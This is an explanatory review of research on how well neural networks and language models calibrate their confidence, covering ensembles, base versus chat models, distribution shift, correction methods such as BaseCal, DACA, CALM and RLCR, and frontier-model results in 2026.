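An ensemble uses more computation than a single model of the same size as its members, so it should be compared with a larger model that uses a similar amount. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a single larger network can reproduce an ensemble's advantages in uncertainty and robustness. They found that an ensemble's performance under shift largely follows from its performance on familiar data. They also found that disagreement among members gives ensembles no distinctive advantage on unfamiliar data, because a larger single model improves in much the same way.

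The 2019 results don't test Abe and colleagues' claim about larger models that match an ensemble's accuracy, though they seem to conflict with it. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under moderate or severe corruption. The claim is about larger models that are as accurate as an ensemble, and these wider networks were no more accurate than the original ones. They were also smaller than the ensemble, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, whereas the ensemble had ten times as many as one network.

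For pretrained models, using extra computation for a larger model has usually worked better than using it for an ensemble. In Tran and colleagues' image experiments, moving up one model size took about four times the computation, the same as running four of the smaller models as an ensemble. The larger single models tended to beat these ensembles on a combined reliability score.

The T5 text models showed a similar pattern. These scores measure how well a model's uncertainty identifies the answers that a person should check, and 1 is the best possible:

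| Test data | One T5-Base | Ensemble of T5-Base models | One T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| New genres in MNLI | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| HANS | 0.811 | 0.826 | 0.875 |

The ensemble barely improved on a single T5-Base on the new genres and did so somewhat more on HANS, while the larger model did considerably better on both. The scores depend on accuracy as well as useful confidence, so they are stronger evidence that the larger model is more useful overall than that it is better calibrated.

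A larger model is not always available, and even the largest one can make overconfident errors that differently trained models don't share. In either case, combining models with different pretraining is the most promising form of ensemble, if the application can run several models for each answer.

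## Why base language models are calibrated, and on which data

Base language models are usually well calibrated when they answer questions directly, although their developers train them only to predict the next token. The best current explanation is that this training already penalises miscalibration. But this explanation covers only data that resemble a reasonable share of the pretraining text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on data unlike that text.

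### How the training loss penalises miscalibration

A base model's training loss is the average negative log probability that it gave to the token that came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, start from a simple case. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% in all these cases, and raising the other answers in proportion, would reduce the loss. If $c$ is the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, the saving per answer is

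$$a\ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

In this case the saving is 0.023. It is zero only if confidence equals accuracy, so a well-trained model shouldn't have a gap between the two that one simple correction would remove.

Training puts much less pressure on the model to correct small calibration errors. If the model were 62% confident and 60% accurate, correcting its confidence would reduce the loss by less than 0.001. Training should therefore remove large errors more reliably than small ones.

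Measurements of next-token predictions fit this account. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, recalibrated 45 published models and found that their loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%. But for a model with a loss of 2.5 per token, even a 0.34% reduction would be compatible with an average gap of up to 6.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

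*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument with a coarser measure. The measure takes all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold, and compares their total probability under the model with their real frequency. If the two differ, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. A match between them is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it involves only one threshold.

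Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated base model must make mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in its pretraining data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. Calibration only requires that the model's probabilities reflect how often it makes these errors.

### From tokens to meanings

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so calibrated next-token probabilities give calibrated answers. Calibration is harder to measure on free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure semantic calibration. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. They take the meaning of the largest group as the model's answer, and that group's share of the samples as the model's confidence.

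Suppose a model answers the question "Which river runs through Vienna?" like this:

| Meaning | Sampled wordings | Share of 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Danube | "Danube" (18), "The Danube" (10), "It's the Danube" (7) | 70% |
| Rhine | "Rhine" (6), "It's the Rhine" (4) | 20% |
| Inn | "The Inn" (5) | 10% |

The semantic confidence is 70%, although no single wording has a share above 36%. The model is semantically calibrated if, across the questions where its largest group has a share of about 70%, that group's answer is right about 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

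Now suppose that the model is right on only 60% of such questions. Correcting this is harder than it was for a single letter, because the model writes one token at a time and must begin the correction with the first. Let $g$ be the chance that an answer with a given opening will end up meaning "Danube". To lower the total share from 70% to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of each opening by

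$$1 - 0.36\,g$$

and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. "Danube" has $g = 1$, so its factor is 0.64. "Rhine" has $g = 0$ and a factor of 1. In the sample, "It's" led to the Danube 7 times out of 11, which gives a factor of 0.77. The correction is easy only if the network can estimate, before it has written anything, where each opening is likely to lead.

### What is proved and what is assumed

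Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated on a dataset if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss on that dataset. They also prove that a model close to meeting either condition is close to meeting the other.

A second proof shows that if the network can easily compute the chances $g$, a slightly larger network could represent the token-by-token correction, but not that training would find it.

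The last step assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unmade. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a related theorem about minimising loss over slightly larger networks, but they have no proof for real language models. The assumption is fairly modest, since even a weak model can satisfy it.

This argument implies that a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which researchers can test without knowing the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters to predict these distributions for five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school maths problems. Models whose adapters succeeded were well calibrated. The adapters did worst when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration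 was poor in both cases.

### Experiments on base models

The main experiments comprised more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Of the four datasets, GSM8K contains primary-school maths problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level maths problems, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its creators selected to be hard for OpenAI's models. Each prompt included five worked examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, for the maths problems only, step-by-step reasoning.

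Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they gave short answers or full sentences. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 1.7 and 3.1 points in these two styles. The measure is a smoothed version of ECE, roughly comparable to ECE with bins 5 points wide.

Base models are well calibrated on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, even though harder questions usually cause overconfidence, as they did in the fine-tuned T5 model. Harder questions apparently make a base model's sampled answers vary more, which lowers its confidence along with its accuracy.

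This pattern did not hold on the maths problems when models reasoned step by step before answering. The same three Qwen3 models then had calibration errors of 20 to 23 points on OpenMathInstruct-2. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned this way. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the condition on $g$, which fails because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. The theory doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. The underconfidence probably arises because separate attempts contain different mistakes, so the right answer is still the most common one even when many attempts fail.

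The experiments also suggest why calibration varies so much more among image classifiers than among language models. The loss argument applies only to a model near a minimum of its loss on new examples, and many classifiers are not near one. Their developers often track the error rate and keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, as happened in some of Guo and colleagues' 2017 experiments, whereas developers of language models track the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

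### Whether larger base models are better calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues found that larger base models were not noticeably better calibrated than smaller ones when they answered directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Because developers often don't publish training details, the researchers also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

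This is less surprising if we separate the two parts of a calibrated model's loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that these are the unpredictability of the text itself and the information in the context that the model fails to use. A model can be calibrated and still miss most of this information, like a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. A larger model can use more of it without becoming better calibrated.

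*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found them poorly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion with much larger models. It tested four base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on several other multiple-choice tests. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included examples.

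These results depended on the format. The models were best calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and they answered with only a letter. Calibration was worse when they wrote out the chosen option. It also got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model chose it too rarely, and twenty examples in the prompt did not fix this. Larger models may therefore have been better calibrated partly because they handled the lettered format better, which would matter less when researchers sample free answers. Recent small models have also usually been trained on far more text than those of 2022.

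Higher accuracy doesn't seem to explain why calibration improves with size. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG Bench tasks. But in Dan and Roth's fine-tuned BERT models, higher accuracy on the shifted data accounted for nearly all the benefit of size.

Newer comparisons give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how robust confidence is to changes in the language of a prompt or answer. It finds that robustness improves slightly with model size, though often inconsistently across models and ways of measuring confidence.

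*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three model sizes only on exam questions where all three gave the same answer, so each was right 54.3% of the time. The Brier score got worse with size, which suggests that larger models are more confident in errors that smaller models also make. This is close to the comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' work. However, questions on which all three models agree are probably unusually easy or misleading, and it is unclear whether models without post-training would show the same trend.

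Base models that are well calibrated on short answers can be poorly calibrated when they generate long passages, and increasing their size helps very little. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base models' uncertainty when generating text with their loss on human text. The two would match in a calibrated model, but the models' uncertainty was much higher, and the gap grew as they wrote more. This calibration error shrank so slowly with scale that, at the paper's example rate, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data.

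### Why the argument depends on the data

The loss argument has to hold on each test dataset separately. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say it is plausible that the argument holds if the dataset resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. They didn't train any of their models only on trivia or school maths, so the argument assumes that pretraining on varied text has much the same effect as training on each test dataset.

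A model can be calibrated on its pretraining data as a whole but miscalibrated on individual topics, because overconfidence on one topic can cancel underconfidence on another, as in Wald and colleagues' example of two hospitals. Training can correct these errors only if the model can tell the topics apart. This is easy for trivia and maths, but could be hard for reliable and unreliable accounts of the same event, for example.

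Calibration may also be poor on rare topics. If questions about a topic make up one in 100,000 pretraining examples, a 10-point error on them adds only about 0.0000002 to the average loss. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the error, unless the same correction also helps elsewhere. For data with no counterpart in pretraining, there is no direct pressure. A model may still be calibrated on such data, but that depends on how well what it learned generalizes, which is outside the scope of this argument.

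Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA as a likely exception. Its questions concern common misconceptions, so the most frequent answers on the web are often wrong, and under their theory a model that matches the web can be miscalibrated on them. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could be well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers. Models can therefore be calibrated even on data outside the theory's conditions, and the question format can matter as much as the topic.

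### A confidence estimate on new tasks

Shift is easier to study when the training data for a confidence estimate are known. Kadavath and colleagues created such a case by adding an output to their base models that estimates the chance of answering a question correctly. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share of right answers as the target. They fine-tuned the whole network along with the new output, then tested it on other tasks. For comparison, they trained a second version on four tasks, all those in the table except GSM8K:

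| Task | Ranking, trained on trivia | Ranking, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing last words) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

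All figures are for the 52-billion-parameter model. The ranking score is the probability that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher estimate than one it usually can't. The Brier score here counts the squared error for only one of the two outcomes, so always estimating 50% would score 0.25.

The estimate was very well calibrated on TriviaQA but often poorly calibrated on the other tasks, where it was mostly too low. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked the problems well but was poorly calibrated, with a Brier score more than four times that of the version also trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its estimates were so uniformly low that they scored worse than a constant estimate of 50%.

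Training on more tasks did not guarantee calibration on a new one. Calibration improved on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on, but the estimates went from mostly too low to too high. Larger models generally ranked questions better on new tasks and were better calibrated on them. The pattern fits the loss argument, since fine-tuning on trivia rewards calibration only on trivia.

The estimates also seemed to reflect the difficulty of a question more than the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different pretraining data. The first model's estimates averaged 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second model did. The second model's estimates averaged 48% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on those that only the first did. These differences are real but small. An estimate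 based mainly on general difficulty could fail when a question looks easy but concerns something missing from the pretraining data.

### What counts as new data for a base model

A fine-tuned classifier's training set is a known list of examples, so a dataset from another source is shifted by definition. A base model's pretraining data may include much of the public web, and developers rarely publish the full list. The pretraining data could contain SNLI's captions, MNLI's genres and the answers to many test questions. A dataset that researchers use to test the model under shift may therefore not be new to it, as is also true for web-pretrained image models.

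Data can also be only partly new, since a newly written question may ask about a fact that thousands of web pages contain. SimpleQA appeared in 2024, after the release of Mistral 7B, one of the tested models. Its questions were new to that model, but most of the facts probably were not. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that rewording a question can by itself greatly change a model's distribution of answers. Sampling one answer to each of several paraphrases separated right from wrong answers better than sampling repeatedly from one wording, but they did not measure calibration error.

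A stronger test needs facts that could not have been in the pretraining data. Private records, such as a company's internal documents, would work, but other researchers could not easily check the results. Events after the training cutoff are easier to share. Language also changes over time, so later text differs in distribution from the training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models pretrained on text from different years and finds that their loss rises with the gap between training and test years, and rises faster for future text than for past text. *TiEBe* (2025) reports that accuracy drops on events from 2023 to 2025, in line with the tested models' cutoffs. Neither result shows how well the models' confidence tracks these changes in performance.

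Choosing the events requires some care, because the cutoff may be uncertain. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cutoffs of 13 base models from the verb tenses they use with different years. The estimates were off by 10 months on average, so a test that relied on them should leave a margin of well over a year.

Questions about later events also come in two kinds, which test different abilities. Some ask about events that can be forecast from what was known before. *SocietyBench* (2026) asks models for the probability that an event will happen within a certain period, after replacing all names and shifting all dates so that models can't recall the outcome. Other questions have answers that have changed, such as who holds a certain office. A base model could be very overconfident on these, because nearly all its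 training text supports the old answer and its samples would agree on it.

There seems to be no direct test of whether base models' answers stay calibrated on questions about events after their training cutoff. In the closest existing work, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared published models on web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce overlap with pretraining data, but they studied next-token predictions rather than answers to questions. A direct test would need matching questions about earlier events, because otherwise calibration error might rise only because the new questions were harder.

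## Chat models compared with their base models

Chat models are usually worse calibrated than their base models. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report made this widely known in 2023 by showing that the pretrained model's probabilities nearly matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. Comparisons of open models have since found the same. Larger chat models are still better calibrated than smaller ones, but mostly because they get more answers right. It is less certain that post-training makes calibration worsen more when the subject changes, because few studies test a model's base and chat versions on both familiar and shifted data.

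### Six pairs of open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU, taking confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. They tested each chat version with the base model's plain prompt and again with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The accuracies for the chat versions below are with the template:

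| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat, plain prompt | ECE, chat, template | 100 minus chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
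| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE, so most of the increase in calibration error came from post-training.

The last column gives the ceiling, which is the ECE of a model that is 100% confident in every answer. The small Gemma chat model is at this ceiling, so its confidence carried almost no information. In all three families the larger chat model had a much lower ECE than the smaller one, but its ceiling was lower too. As a share of the ceiling, ECE went from 54% to 53% in Llama, from 89% to 82% in Qwen and from about 100% to 96% in Gemma. Size therefore helped mainly by raising accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same in a larger set of overconfident models, where accuracy and calibration error had little relation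 except through this ceiling.

The base models' errors in the table are probably overstated. Fifteen of the study's 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several points. The study also describes its ECE as covering all four options, but the figures look like the usual ones for the chosen answer. It gives the small Gemma chat model a Brier score of 0.42, and at 58% accuracy an average over four options can't exceed about 0.35.

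### Stages of post-training

Two studies measured ECE after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the response that people preferred in each pair, and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used the medical exam questions of MedMCQA, and Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, used TriviaQA:

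| After | Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | Olmo 2 7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 21.2 |

DPO raised the calibration error in both models, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems added little. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions and also found that DPO caused most of the miscalibration. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was much better calibrated than the one with DPO. They had predicted this because their explanation of base-model calibration depends on the pretraining loss, which supervised fine-tuning keeps and DPO does not. However, the first two models had errors of 15 and 16 points after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that keeping this loss is not always enough to preserve calibration.

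### Why rewards raise confidence

When a model is rewarded for right answers, its expected reward is highest if it always gives its best guess. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and a base model gives each answer that often. These probabilities minimize the pretraining loss. But with a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected reward for giving A with probability $p$ is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

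Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is that model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ the expected reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the model's probability for A rises from 60% to 92%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it rises to 99%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The change is worthwhile if only the answer counts, because at $\beta = 0.1$ a single sampled answer is right 58% of the time instead of 52%. DPO trains the model toward the same formula, with people's preferences in place of the reward.

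Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models, which score responses during training, often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right. They also cite work finding that training on preferences can make a model stop giving less-preferred answers that may be correct.

### Worse in general or worse under shift

The evidence so far shows that chat models are worse calibrated on ordinary test questions. A separate claim is that they lose more calibration than base models when the domain changes. Testing it requires four measurements:

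$$D = \bigl(\text{ECE}^{\text{chat}}_{\text{shifted}} - \text{ECE}^{\text{chat}}_{\text{familiar}}\bigr) - \bigl(\text{ECE}^{\text{base}}_{\text{shifted}} - \text{ECE}^{\text{base}}_{\text{familiar}}\bigr)$$

If a shift raises a base model's ECE from 5 to 15 points and its chat version's from 20 to 30, $D$ is zero because both increase by 10 points. The chat model's ECE is still twice the base model's on the new data. If the chat model's ECE rises to 40 points instead, $D$ is 10.

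One reason to expect a positive $D$ is that a chat model that is nearly 100% confident in everything, like the small Gemma, has confidence that can barely change, so every point of accuracy it loses adds about a point to its ECE. A base model's confidence can fall along with its accuracy. Computing $D$ again after temperature scaling on familiar data would show whether the chat model's confidence responds to the shift when it no longer starts near 100%.

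Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the test. They took three chat models' answers to questions from several datasets and recorded two confidences in each answer, one from the chat model and one from its base model. Here TriviaQA, on which ECE was lowest among the four free-answer datasets, stands in for familiar data. Each cell gives the rise in ECE from TriviaQA to another dataset, first with the chat model's confidence and then with the base model's:

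| New dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.1 / 21.5 | 21.6 / 20.4 | 22.8 / 20.4 |
| WebQuestions | 21.1 / 15.6 | 10.8 / 8.6 | 15.2 / 13.2 |
| SQuAD | 35.3 / 26.5 | 26.1 / 21.0 | 23.4 / 18.6 |

$D$ is positive in all nine cases, ranging from 1 to 9 points and averaging 4.3. Both confidences refer to the same answers, so accuracy falls equally for both. If both were overconfident throughout, the base model's confidence fell about 4 points further than the chat model's on average. But most of the rise in ECE was common to both, since ECE rose by an average of 18 points even with the base model's confidence.

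The test is rough because the base models judged answers they might not have given themselves. TriviaQA is also an easier dataset, and nothing shows that it was more familiar to these models than the other datasets were.

A study of wording gives a similar picture. Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B by how well the agreement among 12 sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a measure of ranking, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance:

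| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one wording | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| Chat, one wording | 79.2 | 68.1 |
| Base, six wordings | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| Chat, six wordings | 83.6 | 73.1 |

Spreading the samples over six paraphrases of each question barely helped the base model but raised the chat model's score by 4 to 5 points. The chat model's answers depended more on the exact wording, so its consistency on a single wording was a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. But the two models' scores fell by similar amounts between the two datasets, 11.1 points for the chat model and 9.7 for the base model.

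*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) has the most suitable design for the second claim. It fine-tunes models on instructions in widely used languages, then tests them on two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. In languages with little training text, confidence could rise significantly while accuracy improved marginally or not at all. This is consistent with a positive $D$ if accuracy kept up better with confidence in the languages used for fine-tuning. Calibration held up better across all the languages when fine-tuning used label smoothing.

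Instruction tuning may also reduce accuracy. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) finds that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions in most categories of MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, when the prompt contains no worked examples. The comparison doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show how instruction tuning affects calibration.

### Familiar data for a chat model

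Choosing familiar data for these tests is hard because a chat model has several kinds of training data. A dataset can resemble its pretraining text but not its instruction examples, or the reverse. Preference data often have no right answer, so calibration on them is undefined.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) treats the instruction examples as familiar data and a benchmark such as MMLU as shifted data. It finds that models are overconfident on MMLU after instruction tuning, whichever instruction dataset the developers used. On this view, supervised fine-tuning rewards calibration on the instruction examples but doesn't ensure it on exam questions, which would explain the errors of 15 and 16 points after that stage.

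This definition also makes the two claims hard to separate. If MMLU is shifted data for the chat model but familiar to the base model, the usual finding that chat models are worse calibrated on MMLU is already a finding about shift. A better test would use two sets of questions that are equally hard and equally common in the pretraining text, only one of which was covered in post-training. Outside researchers could run this test on models such as Olmo 2, whose training data is public.

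The six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were worse calibrated with the template used in their post-training than without it, so a familiar format does not protect calibration either.

### Ways of reading confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities of its tokens, from agreement among repeated samples, or from a percentage it states. A fourth method, called P(True), asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to "true". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these signals are not interchangeable and that users normally see only the text. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities can still mislead users.

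The methods disagree about how much calibration worsens on harder data. These are the ECEs of Tan and colleagues' chat models on TriviaQA, then on Natural Questions:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 17.3 → 45.3 | 34.1 → 55.6 | 21.2 → 44.0 |
| Repeated sampling | 24.4 → 49.3 | 35.8 → 51.9 | 19.1 → 41.8 |
| Stated percentage | 17.7 → 26.9 | 28.9 → 47.2 | 20.5 → 20.3 |
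| P(True) | 24.8 → 44.4 | 21.1 → 37.2 | 20.6 → 31.2 |

Olmo 2's calibration worsened by 23 points when measured with its token probabilities, but did not worsen when measured with its stated percentages. Stated percentages looked best under this shift, but on MMLU the same Llama model had an ECE of 20.1 points with stated percentages and 10.7 with token probabilities.

Some of the disagreement comes from the formulas. An average token probability can be high even when the answer is doubtful. If a model gives a first name 30% probability and then gives the surname near certainty, the average is about 65%, but the chance of producing the full name is only about 30%. This may be partly why the base models' confidence was so poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, even though base models are well calibrated on hard factual questions when confidence is measured by repeated sampling. The sampling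 score in the table is a rescaled measure of how varied the answers are, so it isn't strictly a probability either.

Even the verdict on base models depends on the method. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to rate each of the four options separately, the average ECE was:

| Method | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 60.8 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 50.1 |

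The chat models were worse with every method, but the base models' stated percentages were also very poor. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that expresses high confidence in whichever option it is asked about does badly on this test.

The chat models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own. Moving the same answer into the user's message lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 points, depending on the method, and lowered ECE by 10 to 26. The effect also appeared on maths problems and common misconceptions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where confidence differed by 8 to 22 points. Users can therefore get a better-calibrated confidence estimate from a chat model by pasting its answer into a new message, without access to the weights.

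### Corrections on new domains

A base model can be used to correct its chat version's confidence. Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, trains a small linear map from the chat model's internal representation to the base model's, then computes confidence with the base model's output layer. Training requires questions but no answers. When they trained BaseCal on one dataset and tested it on another, ECE was on average no higher than when they used the same dataset for training and testing. With temperature scaling, testing on a different dataset raised ECE by 8.9 points.

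This makes BaseCal more stable, but not necessarily better calibrated. On Llama 3.1 8B, its ECE averaged 20 points over the four datasets even without a switch, compared with 6 for temperature scaling. Adding the loss from the switch brings temperature scaling to roughly 15 to 18 points, depending on how the average was taken, still below BaseCal's 20. BaseCal's main advantage is that it needs no labelled answers.

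Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, fits a temperature that brings the chat model's confidence close to the base model's. It uses only the questions where both models choose the same answer, since on the others the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. On MedMCQA, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 points, with a small open model as the reference. The temperature was fitted on unlabelled questions from the target task, so this result doesn't show that the correction transfers to an unseen domain. Developers can, however, refit it in a new domain without labels.

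Other methods change the training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, introduce CALM, which fine-tunes a chat model while discouraging it from concentrating its probability on one answer. They trained on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions from four exam-style datasets:

| Model | ECE, untreated | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, untreated → CALM |
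|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 66.8 → 64.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 44.7 → 45.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 59.7 → 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 59.8 → 51.6 |

Temperature scaling brought ECE below 6 points in all four models when Jin and colleagues fitted the temperature on the same kind of questions, but a temperature fitted on other kinds made calibration worse in two of them. CALM lowered ECE in every model, but Mistral lost 8 points of accuracy, and Llama lost nearly 6 on a set of other benchmarks. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between runs. On free-form answers, CALM training on one trivia dataset lowered the average calibration error on another only from 8.5 to 6.7 points and did not help Olmo 2.

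CALM pushes confidence down without checking whether it is accurate. A reward can target calibration directly. RLCR, a method from 2025, has the model state a confidence $q$ and pays

$$z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average to the second term if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it states 100%, so honesty pays. The reward still rises with accuracy, which gives the model no reason to answer badly on purpose.

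*CALIBER* (2026) uses a related method to test whether such training carries over to other subjects. It trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, then evaluates them on science questions (GPQA), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. This method generally gave better calibration than methods that train a single confidence estimate, though some of those were slightly better at ranking answers. Clear calibration errors remained on the new subjects.

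### Frontier models in 2026

Developers seldom publish calibration results for their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Independent tests provide some of the missing results. They mostly use stated confidence and have no base model for comparison, so they show how well calibrated these systems are but not how post-training affected their calibration.

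Very hard questions still produce severe overconfidence. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that experts wrote to be too difficult for the models of the time. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 40.4% of them correctly with a calibration error of 56 points, close to the 59.6 points of a model with the same accuracy that is always certain. Faulty questions caused some of this error, and revising them raised accuracy to 48.2% and lowered the error to 49 points. Error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so the model's confidence barely changed.

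Research problems are harder still. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10% of the conjectures. The estimates were still informative, since a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't 71% of the time. It resolved 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 it rated below 60%.

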